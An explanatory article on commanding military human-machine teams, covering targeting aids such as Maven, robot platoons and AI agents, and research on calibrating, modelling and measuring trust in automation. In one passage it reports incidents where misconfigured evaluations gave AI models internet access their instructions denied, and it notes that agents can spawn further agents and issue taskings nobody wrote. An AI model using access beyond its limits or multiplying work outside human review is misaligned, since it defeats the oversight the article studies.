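# Military leadership of human-machine teams and the calibration of trust in AI

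## What commanding a mixed force of people and AI involves

In military usage, a human-machine team is a unit in which people and AI systems do parts of the same task and depend on each other's work. The machines may be physical, such as drones or ground robots, or software that picks out targets in video or drafts plans. A person still commands the unit, and armed forces are working out what that person has to learn, how far to trust the machines, and how to direct and correct them. Most of the published evidence comes from American, Israeli and Australian forces, and much of it is from surveys and simulations.

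Military plans are advancing faster than that evidence. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that the acting U.S. Army secretary ordered the creation of a command for autonomous systems on 1 October 2026. The command is to field teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, among other things, by fiscal 2028. The same article describes an Army Research Laboratory study in which 13 soldiers ran a mixed air and ground formation through a two-week simulation. The soldiers adapted quickly, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. These results are encouraging for a small formation in a simulator, but they give little indication of how a brigade would perform under fire.

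### One company, one day

In this composite example, the captain of an infantry company has orders to retake a village. The company's robots come from an experimental platoon that *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025) describes from Army exercises in Georgia and California. Its planning software comes from a 2026 trial. *The robots are coming* (Defense News, 2024) reported a mission resembling the captain's at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert, where drones scouted a village for a hidden infantry company before armed machines went in.

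The robot platoon has 18 soldiers, all infantry. Four form its headquarters. Five run the air section, which has a reconnaissance drone, an armed drone that drops munitions, and a loitering munition (a small missile that circles until its operator sends it into a target). The other nine run the ground section, which has three gun-carrying vehicles, two four-legged robots and a pair of small drones. Each gun vehicle takes two soldiers, one to drive and one to fire.

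In the morning, the captain marks objectives and routes on a shared map, and the planning assistant returns several courses of action to compare. The Army Research Laboratory's prototype, COA-GPT, works roughly like this. According to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration*, a release on DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, it could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. That is the developer's own claim, and it covers only speed. The captain has to judge whether the plans are good, and may pick one, change it or reject it.

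The captain also has to decide that morning whether to keep the robot platoon whole or send its four-legged robots with the squad that will clear the buildings. Young and Winstead think the platoon fights better together, though their robot operators sometimes joined a lead squad to look behind walls and up stairs. The captain has to ration batteries too, and divide up radio frequencies because the drones, robots and radios can jam one another.

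On the approach, the commander has to keep drones farthest forward, ground robots behind them and riflemen last, so that a machine meets the enemy first. In the exercises this often failed because the lead riflemen opened fire too early and lost the protection the robots were there to give. The ground robots also lose their control link at long range. A drone can relay the signal, but it may then not be free to watch the village.

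Then the software flags a vehicle as a possible target. The 4th Infantry Division has trained AI models to do this. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) reports that in the division's exercises, the commander reviews the information and decides whether to order a fire mission. The captain may have very little time to review it. If the strike goes ahead, a drone surveys the damage, the sergeant in charge of the ground section directs the robots' machine guns much as a weapons squad leader would, and the captain decides when the riflemen go in.

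Little of this day is spent operating machines. The soldiers Young and Winstead describe became proficient with all the equipment in a week and mastered it, including its faults, in about two. Learning how the machines change the timing of an attack, which is the leader's job, took further exercises.

### Three kinds of AI

The captain's software for flagging targets is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an assessment or an action that a person may accept or refuse. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform built mainly by Palantir. It puts feeds from many sensors on one map and uses AI to mark possible targets. At company level the captain would more likely use Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's replacement for its separate command systems. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) describes it as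 shared data, apps and AI for every echelon from soldier to corps. In July 2026 the general commanding the division testing the system called it "functional but not optimized".

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what a Maven user sees on screen. A yellow box appears around a possible target in live video. The user can select it, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Checking a target the software has marked is fairly easy, because the user can see the video and other sensors may cover the same spot. It is much harder to check for what the software missed. The military adopted these tools because it had more footage than its analysts could watch, so quite possibly nobody looks at footage where the software marks nothing.

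CSIS also cites an assessment in which about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The article relies partly on Palantir's own documents. It gives figures for speed and headcount but none for how often the labels are right, which a commander would most want to know. Even a good accuracy figure from a headquarters might not hold for a company at the front, where Heininger reports that data and computing power are far scarcer.

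Uncrewed vehicles are the second kind, and their autonomy mostly concerns movement. At an exercise in Morocco, shown in CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), an operator set a vehicle's destination with a few clicks on a laptop and it found its own way around obstacles, while a person fired its machine gun by remote control. Many systems do less. The retired soldiers Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, whose analysis Military Times summarises, note that most of Ukraine's ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. The leader sees the vehicle's position and camera feed, and decides where it goes, what it is for and who may fire. While the link holds, the leader can check whether the vehicle arrived and what is in front of it. If the link drops, there may be nothing to check until the vehicle comes back.

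An AI agent is an AI model given tools, memory and a goal so that it can carry out a series of steps without a command for each. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven't changed much since Napoleon* (2025) expects agents to take over routine staff tasks in headquarters. The leader sets the goal, the tools and the limits, then sees mostly the finished product, perhaps with a log of the steps. Nichols (2026), a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, points out in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that agents can create further agents and issue taskings that no human wrote, so even with logs there can be more to check than anyone has time to read. The limits also need checking, because they may not work as intended. Nichols recalls that three evaluations by the AI company Anthropic caused real incidents because a misconfiguration gave its models internet access that their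 instructions said they did not have.

Analysts disagree about how much work AI agents should do in command. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from INSS at the U.S. National Defense University, rejects agents as the main drivers of military command, partly because systems built for speed can escalate faster than people can follow. Nichols is far more enthusiastic about agents, but he too would start them on intelligence and cyber work and hold back from using them for lethal force.

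The categories sometimes overlap. COA-GPT gives advice, but its developers also describe leaders using it to direct "agentic AI". For the captain, the practical test is whether the machine's output goes through a person before the next step.

### Mission command and the making of leaders

The U.S. Army, like many of its allies, commands its people through mission command, in which the leader states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to decide how to do it. The Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. The reformers had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Under the German system, a commander gave subordinates a clear goal, resources and a time frame. They then had to act on the situation as they saw it, even against earlier directives,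 provided they stayed within the commander's intent.

Commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation must achieve and why, meant to guide subordinates when their orders no longer fit the situation. Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to hold a crossroads until dusk so that enemy reinforcements cannot reach the village. If the lieutenant finds the crossroads under water and the enemy using a track to the east, he can block the track instead because he knows the purpose of the order. A drone flying between preset waypoints cannot adapt in this way because its instructions contain only coordinates.

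For some years the Army confused the meaning of "mission command" by also using the term for its computer systems. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explain that the 2019 manual dropped that usage and brought back "command and control" for the general exercise of authority. Mission command is one approach to command and control, and according to the manual it requires competent subordinates, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the task.

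Armies produce those conditions through leader development, the schooling, assignments, exercises and self-study that prepare people to command. An American infantry captain has typically completed a commissioning programme, a basic officer course, a spell leading a platoon and a further course for captains, along with a good deal of reading. The lieutenants have had part of the same preparation, which is a large part of why a two-sentence intent works on them. The machines are prepared differently and often arrive at short notice (the Army is preparing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The Army's personnel staff asks how the service must redesign leader development for forces that team people with machines, in a list of research questions published in Air University's *Human-Machine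 Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*.

Rowland and Hester think mission command should eventually extend to the machines. They picture soldiers moving from operating single systems to supervising several, then coordinating mixed teams, and finally commanding autonomous formations by intent. Their reason is span of control, the number of subordinates or machines one leader can direct effectively. A brigade cannot use robots in quantity if each one needs a soldier at the controls, and the 18-soldier platoon still works almost that way.

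### Reliability, trust and reliance

People use "trust" loosely to mean several things. One is reliability, which is how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions. If trials show that the captain's software labels 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly in clear desert daylight, that figure is its reliability in those conditions, and it does not cover dusk or smoke. Trustworthiness is broader and covers the properties that justify depending on a system for a given task, such as resistance to an enemy's attempts to fool it.

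Trust is the captain's willingness to depend on the system when being wrong would have consequences. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a Swiss study of military human-machine teams, borrows a definition from research on organisations, which adds that the trusting party accepts being vulnerable whether or not it can monitor the other. Reliance is what the captain then does with the output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it.

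Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss what the machine fails to report. For example, a captain might order a strike on a water truck that the software has marked as a missile launcher, because the software has been right all day, even though the water tank is plain in the video. Or the software might mark nothing in a line of trees, so nobody studies them and an anti-tank team there goes unnoticed. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output when it is right. After two false alarms before noon, the captain may dismiss a correct warning about a camouflaged gun and send a platoon across its field of fire.

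Rickli and colleagues write that overusing the machine dangerously reduces human control, while underusing it wastes its capabilities. Trust calibration means matching trust to what the system can do in the situation at hand.

Behaviour alone is a poor guide to trust. The riflemen fired before the robots made contact, which Young and Winstead treat as a problem of tempo. It might look like distrust of the robots, and a commander who read it that way would probably prescribe the wrong training.

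### Why trust between soldiers does not carry over

Lt. Col. Scott McMahan, an Army doctrine writer, advised treating an AI writing tool "like a resourceful and motivated young officer", DefenseScoop reported. This is reasonable advice about checking a draft, but the comparison leaves out most of what makes a young officer trustworthy.

Commanding a mixed force involves training people and AI together. A captain who has watched a sergeant read ground well for a year can guess how the sergeant will manage in an unfamiliar wood, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. AI skills are less consistent, and a model can succeed at a hard task but fail at an easy one. Nichols cites test results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, then failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.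 A unit may also have to change models, and what it has learned about one model's mistakes may not apply to the replacement. CBS News's sources said that Maven's interface relied on Anthropic's Claude, and CSIS reports that a contract dispute led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

Soldiers and robots do not share danger either. In the robot platoon this is deliberate, because the robots go first so that no soldier has to. Soldiers trust each other partly because a careless comrade also puts himself at risk, and a robot has no such reason to be careful.

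Accountability is the hardest part to replace. When a person fails, Nichols writes, there is someone to retrain, relieve or punish, whereas an agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. The commander therefore bears the agent's share of the responsibility. Errors can also spread differently than they do among soldiers, because a thousand agents may run on the same model and fail together.

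Soldiers can trust a machine that has not trained with them and cannot be held accountable. Paratroopers trust their parachutes because they know how a parachute behaves and because a qualified person packed and inspected it. People disagree about which kind of trust AI calls for. Nichols argues that leaders should command AI agents as subordinates, qualifying them on real missions and telling them the intent of the mission while keeping the risk for themselves. Another view is that AI is equipment, however capable, and judgement stays with the leader; an American officer in Morocco told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating his decisions to a computer. A third view treats trust as a property of the whole organisation, because a captain with a minute to decide depends on everyone who tested the system, maintained it, set its limits and reported its earlier failures.

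## What makes trust in a machine appropriate, and how it is measured

All three views assume that there is a right amount of trust for a given machine and task, and that a captain can trust it too much or too little. Psychologists and engineers developed most of the theory behind that assumption between the 1990s and 2015. They studied pilots, plant operators and volunteers at simulated controls, so the machines in their experiments were mostly autopilots, alarms and pumps. The theory fits the captain's flagging software quite well, but it fits AI agents less well because an agent can make mistakes in steps that nobody watches.

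### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes two opposite errors. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as in automation bias. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as in algorithm aversion. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a real case of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

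Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is, and even a good alarm for a rare event will often give false warnings. They also describe automation abuse, in which designers automate a function and managers install the result with little thought for the person who has to work with it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so if a soldier ignores the flagging software, the fault may lie with whoever set its threshold, in which case telling the soldier to trust it would not help.

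### What trust rests on

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The definition that Rickli and colleagues borrowed, a willingness to be vulnerable, is a step closer to action. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the intention becomes reliance if circumstances allow. A captain may trust the planning assistant and intend to use it but have no time to enter the data. Anyone who counted only how often the captain used it would wrongly conclude that the captain distrusted it.

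In their account, people base their trust in a machine on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including its reliability. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether its present use is one they intended.

In trials, the flagging software labelled 95 vehicles in 100 correctly, which is information about its performance. If the captain also knows its process, which is to pick out vehicles largely by their outline, he or she has reason to doubt it when a tarpaulin covers a truck, even before it has made an error. If the developers built the software to find armour in open desert, using it in a village full of farm trucks falls outside its purpose, however good the trial record.

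Trust between people often starts with performance and ends in faith in the other person's motives, but with machines the order can reverse. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for began with faith in it and judged its dependability and predictability later. Soldiers mostly learn about new equipment in a similar way, through a briefing. Trust that rests on several grounds also tends to last better than trust that rests on one, so a captain who knows only a system's accuracy figure has little other reason to trust it after it performs badly.

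Two people can also trust the same machine differently. Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments in a later paper with the same title, *Trust in Automation* (2015), and sorted the causes of trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the workload, the risk and how confident the person feels that day. Learned trust comes from what the person has heard about the particular system and seen it do. A lieutenant who refuses to use a drone may dislike all automation, may be too busy to launch it, or may have watched it crash yesterday. The captain would need to know the reason before responding.

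Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The finding surprised the field. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. The result suggests that a personality test would be a poor way to choose people to monitor automation.

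### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fail to match a machine's capability, including poor calibration and poor resolution. They use calibration narrowly, to refer only to the overall level of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. If the software's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% at dusk and a captain's trust barely drops, that trust has poor resolution, even if its level would be about right on average.

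Trust is specific when a person trusts the right part of the machine at the right time. The captain might reasonably trust the software to find vehicles but not to tell a fuel truck from a missile launcher. Lee and See call this functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that the captain's trust falls when smoke drifts across the camera and recovers when the smoke clears.

Under good conditions, people can confine their distrust to the component that failed. In the laboratory studies Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. The operators could see which controller had failed.

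People are worse at judging which machine was at fault when results arrive late and several machines contributed. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 adults, all video-game players, command a carrier group in a naval game. The players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send forward and another how many to keep back. The players had 30 seconds for each decision, and each decision changed the situation they faced later. They changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but they often blamed the wrong adviser and revised decisions that had little to do with the loss. In a company attack, planning software, target flags and robots likewise all contribute to a result that the captain sees hours later. The games lasted seven minutes at most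 and the players were not soldiers, so the study shows that the error happens easily but not how often trained officers would make it.

Military systems also build on one another. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, Mayer (2023) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment writes that people must trust AI to process sensor data before they can let autonomous vehicles work beside soldiers, and that planning software for larger operations requires a further layer of trust. He thinks the consequences of misjudged trust grow with each layer. An officer at headquarters might check a plan carefully and still miss an error that came from a camera nobody there had thought about.

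### When to act on a flag

A person can accept a machine's output about as often as the machine is right and still have poorly calibrated trust in it. The figures below are invented, but the reasoning applies to any alarm.

A detector flags 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of friendly ones. Wrongly engaging a friendly vehicle is nine times as harmful as wrongly holding fire on a hostile one, so the two harms are given values of 9 and 1. Let p be the chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − p) from engaging and p from holding fire. Engaging is therefore the better choice only when p is greater than 9 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 0.9.

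Whether a flag clears that threshold depends on the base rate, which is the share of vehicles in the area that are hostile. The table compares two areas with 1,000 vehicles each.

| Per 1,000 vehicles | Half are hostile | A tenth are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Friendly vehicles flagged | 25 | 45 |
| Chance that a flagged vehicle is hostile | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Hostile vehicles not flagged | 25 | 5 |
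| Cost of engaging every flagged vehicle | 250 | 410 |
| Cost of engaging nothing | 500 | 100 |

The captain should act on a flag in the area where half the vehicles are hostile. Where a tenth are hostile, 95 of the 140 flags are right (0.68), so the captain should not act on a flag alone. Engaging every flagged vehicle there would do about four times as much harm as having no detector and never firing. The machine has the same error rates in both areas, but the captain should rely on it differently. Given the harm assigned to each kind of error, a flag is enough by itself only where at least about 32% of the vehicles are hostile.

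The flag is still useful in the second area, since it raises the chance that the vehicle is hostile from 0.10 to 0.68 and shows the captain where to look. Suppose a drone crew then examines the vehicle, and its error rates are the same as the detector's but its errors are independent. If the crew also judges the vehicle hostile, the chance rises to about 0.98. But a crew that has already seen the software's yellow box may not be judging independently, in which case its agreement raises the chance by less.

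When fewer vehicles are hostile, flags become less dependable but the absence of a flag becomes more dependable. Where half the vehicles are hostile, one unflagged vehicle in 20 is an enemy. Where a tenth are, it is about one in 170. A captain who simply trusted the system less in the second area would lack functional specificity and misjudge the unflagged vehicles.

A real captain would not have such exact numbers. The base rate has to come from intelligence or the captain's own judgement, and it can change within minutes if families start to leave the village by car. The detector's error rates will also change with conditions. The ratio of nine to one is another assumption, and the laws of war do not reduce the protection of civilians to a ratio. The arithmetic is mainly useful for showing that the captain has to ask about more than the detector's accuracy.

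The U.S. Army has asked soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides, describes a questionnaire in which 22 soldiers gave this threshold for a person, a four-legged robot and a vehicle, at successive stages from finding a target to striking it. Ten soldiers completed a pilot version that compared "weapons tight", under which they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, with "weapons free", under which they may fire at anything not identified as friendly. The slides do not include the soldiers' answers.

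Even with the answers, a reported confidence of 90% would match the 0.9 in the example only if the developers had made sure it did. Parakh and Feigh showed some of their players a confidence score based on how strongly the program favoured its chosen option, but a program can strongly favour a bad option.

### How trust changes with experience

People rely on a machine they trust, and relying on it shows them more of how it behaves, which changes their trust. In the studies that Lee and See review, trust falls after a fault and recovers gradually if the fault was temporary. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until the operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. One analysis found that most of a fault's effect comes at once and the rest fades exponentially. The resulting equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how operators relied on the automation.

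Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one. A driver will soon correct for a gun vehicle that always pulls to the left, but a vehicle that occasionally stops for no reason is much harder to plan around.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) formally models how trust changes with experience. Trust is a number between 0 and 1, and a beta distribution (a curve over that range whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β) describes where it probably lies. α grows by a fixed amount, w<sub>s</sub>, each time the robot succeeds, and β grows by another fixed amount, w<sub>f</sub>, each time it fails. Expected trust is α / (α + β). If w<sub>f</sub> is larger than w<sub>s</sub>, a failure changes trust more than a success does, as happens in people. Because α and β accumulate, a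 single event matters less as experience builds up.

For example, a soldier who starts with α and β both at 2 has an expected trust of 0.50. In this example, each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 3 to β. If the robot fails on its first task, expected trust drops to 2/7, or 0.29. If it succeeds ten times first, trust rises to 12/14, or 0.86, and a failure then reduces it to 12/17, or 0.71. The early failure lowers trust by 0.21 and the late one by 0.15. In the long run, this soldier's trust in a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would settle near 0.86, below the robot's actual success rate.

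The model predicts stated trust fairly well. According to *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested it on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission, and its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. People's ratings of their trust do not necessarily show whether they would use the drones.

The model also seems to miss the effect of early failures. Because its gains are fixed, the order of successes and failures doesn't change the final level of trust. In the example, a soldier who sees one failure followed by ten successes ends at 12/17, the same as the soldier who saw the failure last. But Lee and See cite evidence that order matters. When a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people's trust in it and reliance on it stay lower, while trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines.

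The likely reason is that the ten successes may never happen. A soldier who has lost faith in a robot leaves it in the truck, sees nothing more of what it can do, and stays at 0.29. Lee and See describe this loop and note that it depends on the type of machine. An operator can watch the output of a system that only provides information, such as flags on a screen beside the live video, without relying on it, but can see what a system that carries out actions can do only when someone lets it act. If they are right, a bad first week should reduce trust in a ground robot for longer than it reduces trust in the flagging software.

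High expectations can do similar harm. Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they see an error. A system's reputation also affects trust. In one study, false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. A sergeant's remarks about a new drone, accurate or not, might therefore shift a platoon's trust before anyone has flown it.

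The level of reliability at which trust collapses varies between systems. Researchers have put it at 90%, 70% and 60%. It varies partly because people compare the machine with themselves, so their self-confidence affects their trust. Drivers lost more trust in an imperfect navigation aid in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, the experimenters modelled automation on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

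### Why reliable machines get less scrutiny

The more reliable a machine is, the less often checking it turns up an error, so a busy operator will spend the time elsewhere. The operator then sees fewer of the errors that do occur, which makes the machine look even more reliable. Lee and See describe this as a cycle in which greater trust leads to less vigilant monitoring, which leads to more trust. They also cite an argument that checking less can be sensible, since monitoring takes time and failures are rare.

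Most of the experiments behind this gave people several jobs at once. When operators had to monitor highly reliable automation while doing other tasks, they missed many of its failures. When monitoring was their only job, they caught almost all of them. Researchers found the same thing with experienced pilots and with rare faults, so the result was not limited to inexperienced participants or machines that failed unrealistically often. The captain on the approach to the village is tracking drones, batteries, radios and riflemen as well as flags, which is much closer to the condition in which people missed failures.

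A reliable machine can also make other evidence seem redundant. After a long run of correct labels, the captain may see no need to check the video, which clearly showed the water truck's tank.

A more reliable machine can still be better, even if soldiers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose software labels 1,000 vehicles and is right 80% of the time. It makes 200 errors, and an alert soldier who catches 90% of them misses 20. Better software that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 errors. If the soldier still catches half, ten are missed and the unit is better off, even though each error is more likely to go unnoticed. If the soldier has stopped checking altogether, all 20 are missed and the unit has gained time but no accuracy. These figures are invented too, and where a real unit falls between them has to be measured. The comparison also becomes more complicated if an enemy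 learns what fools the software, because the enemy can then choose when its rare errors happen.

Averages also don't show who is responsible for catching the errors that remain. A commander who relies on a person to catch the machine's errors relies on that person most when the machine has been right for weeks, and the experiments suggest that people are worst at catching errors then. Short periods of manual control helped people catch more failures in at least one experiment, but whether training can fix the problem for soldiers is a separate question.

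### Three ways to measure trust

Researchers can ask people about their trust, observe how they use the machine, or record their physiological responses, and each method measures something different.

Questionnaires are cheap and can record why people trust or distrust a machine. A widely used checklist has 12 statements about trust and distrust, which people rate on a seven-point scale. Soldiers cannot fill in a form during an attack, so they answer before or afterwards, and one rating has to cover the whole event. Their answers may also reflect which machine they would like to trust rather than which one they would rely on. In experiments that Lee and See cite, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to ignore the automated aids.

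Observing behaviour avoids some of these problems. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists five things to record. Compliance is following the machine's recommendation. Delegation is handing over a task one could do by hand. Intervention is overriding the machine. Reliance, as the paper uses the term, is leaving the machine alone, even when it errs. Response time is how long the person takes to act on an alert. Software can log all five without interrupting anyone. An earlier review by Ranes and others rated behavioural measures as the best and most suitable for military aviation.

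Behaviour has causes other than trust, though, as with the riflemen who fired too early. A count of acceptances is also little evidence of whether they were appropriate. If a machine is right 90 times in 100, a soldier who accepts 90 of its outputs may look perfectly calibrated despite having accepted all ten errors and rejected ten correct outputs. To judge calibration, the researcher has to know which outputs were wrong and count acceptances of correct and wrong outputs separately, which is rarely possible outside a controlled exercise.

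Physiological measures such as heart rate, pupil size and gaze can be recorded continuously and do not depend on what people say. Ranes and colleagues think they mostly track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. A captain's pulse will rise on the approach to a defended village however good the software is. Gaze may be more informative because it can show whether someone checked the raw video before accepting a label. However, people check for reasons other than distrust.

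### What the Armaments Center learned from 114 soldiers

Army researchers have tried to build a measure of trust specifically for AI weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes their work at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey, part of a Pentagon programme on calibrated trust that began in 2023. The researchers argued that existing questionnaires came mostly from civilians or from young military personnel with little field experience, and so left out what matters in battle.

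The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. Thirteen took part in a table-top wargame and ten watched demonstrations of drones dropping munitions. Twenty-six used a lethal drone and an armed four-legged robot in a virtual environment. Eighteen took part in force-on-force exercises over three weeks, and 23 took part in an event that linked new sensors, weapons and planning software through one network. The remaining 24 fired or dropped live or training rounds, 18 with the drone and six with the robot. The researchers also fitted soldiers with audio recorders and body cameras, and spent a month alongside them.

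The research team wrote questions, with help from soldiers at West Point, that compared the machine with a "battle buddy". For instance, the soldiers rated whether they would rely on it to cover a flank, stay concealed or avoid killing friendly troops. The team ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. If the questionnaire measured trust, the questions about trust should have grouped together sensibly.

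Mezzacappa and colleagues found that the questions in a trust questionnaire fell into four groups. One concerned whether the device followed the mission plan and worked properly, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust that ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis drew on three events with a total of 67 participants, a small sample for sorting questions into four groups.

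This negative result may mean that the questions were badly written, as the team suggests. It may also mean that soldiers do not have a single attitude to an armed robot, and think separately about whether it works and whether it will hurt them. Free-text answers from 88 soldiers, which Mezzacappa summarises in the slides, give some support to the second explanation. The most frequent requests were that the weapon be simple to use, be reliable and not slow the unit down. Soldiers also wanted kill switches and a display of the system's status. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Lee and See's scheme covers some of these concerns under performance, but operators in a pasteurisation plant have no close equivalent to the soldiers' worry about their own safety.

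The live-fire event also showed how hard it is to collect such data. The researchers had planned to compare groups of soldiers whose drones performed with different levels of success, but the exercise ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it zeroed the weapon and completed a round of practice. The team had not yet analyzed much of the recorded material when it published, and it reported no figures for how much the soldiers trusted any of the systems.

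### Does stated trust predict use?

Ranes and colleagues, at the Army's aeromedical laboratory in Alabama, tested this directly with 17 Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes on a computer-based simulation, doing four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could switch on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

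Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation. After each trial, they completed the 12-item checklist on the automation they had just used. The software logged their actions.

Aviators with a higher general propensity to trust also reported more trust after the trials. Neither measure predicted how much they used the automation, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they accepted the prompts, but the task and the workload did predict their use of it. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They accepted prompts more often when they felt busier. Greater use of automation was associated with better scores, but it did not make the work feel lighter, perhaps because the aviators still monitored the automation.

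The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. This may be what Lee and See call poor resolution, but reliance should change only when a difference in reliability affects which choice is better, as in the example of the flagged vehicles. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough to hand off work. Five minutes is also a short time to notice the difference while doing four tasks at once.

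The aviators kept automation on longer when they spent more time delegating by choice than when they responded to prompts. Ranes and colleagues infer that operators should keep control over when to use it. This is plausible, but the aviators chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have chosen those where automation was worth leaving on.

The study's main result also warrants some caution, because the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship between trust and use. With 17 people, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The checklist also produced one score for the automation as a whole, while use varied sharply from task to task, so a questionnaire for each task might have tracked use better. Finally, Lee and See include vulnerability in their definition of trust, but a poor score in a desktop simulation puts nobody at risk.

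Older work found a closer connection between trust and reliance. Lee and See conclude that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, but they stress that trust does not fully determine reliance. In one experiment they describe, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same automatic controller. Trust was more strongly related to delegation when people knew they were dealing with a machine, possibly because they felt they then kept final responsibility.

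These findings are compatible if trust matters most when people have time to choose and something to lose, and less when they are overloaded and will take any help available. Nobody has shown this for soldiers, and the aeromedical study is too small to settle it. A captain who asks soldiers whether they trust the flagging software will learn something about their experience with it and their worries. To find out whether they rely on it at the right moments, the captain needs an exercise in which someone knows which flags are wrong.

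## The view that AI agents should be led as subordinates

Nichols, the Air Force cyber officer, argues that an AI agent that acts on a commander's intent is a subordinate, and that "use" is a word for tools. He wants commanders to have results from exercises with known answers for every agent they field, showing how often it gets a particular job right. He wants them to treat those results as they would a soldier's qualifications.

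The argument applies even if agents have no minds. An officer who gives an agent a goal may not check its work until it has taken hundreds of steps, so the officer has delegated a task, whatever the machine is called. Armies have long delegated to people they cannot watch, and much of what they have learned concerns the duties of the superior, who must find out what the subordinate can do, explain the purpose, set limits and answer for the result. An operator's manual imposes few of these duties. Nichols points out that the U.S. Army already does something similar with mine-detection dogs. It classes the dog as a tool, but it assigns dog teams missions and tracks their readiness.

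In his scheme, agents become a military unit when they have a human commander, a mission and an intent. The commander has to learn what each agent can do and turn the intent into tasks they can carry out. Trust then comes from seeing how the agents perform when they are out of contact.

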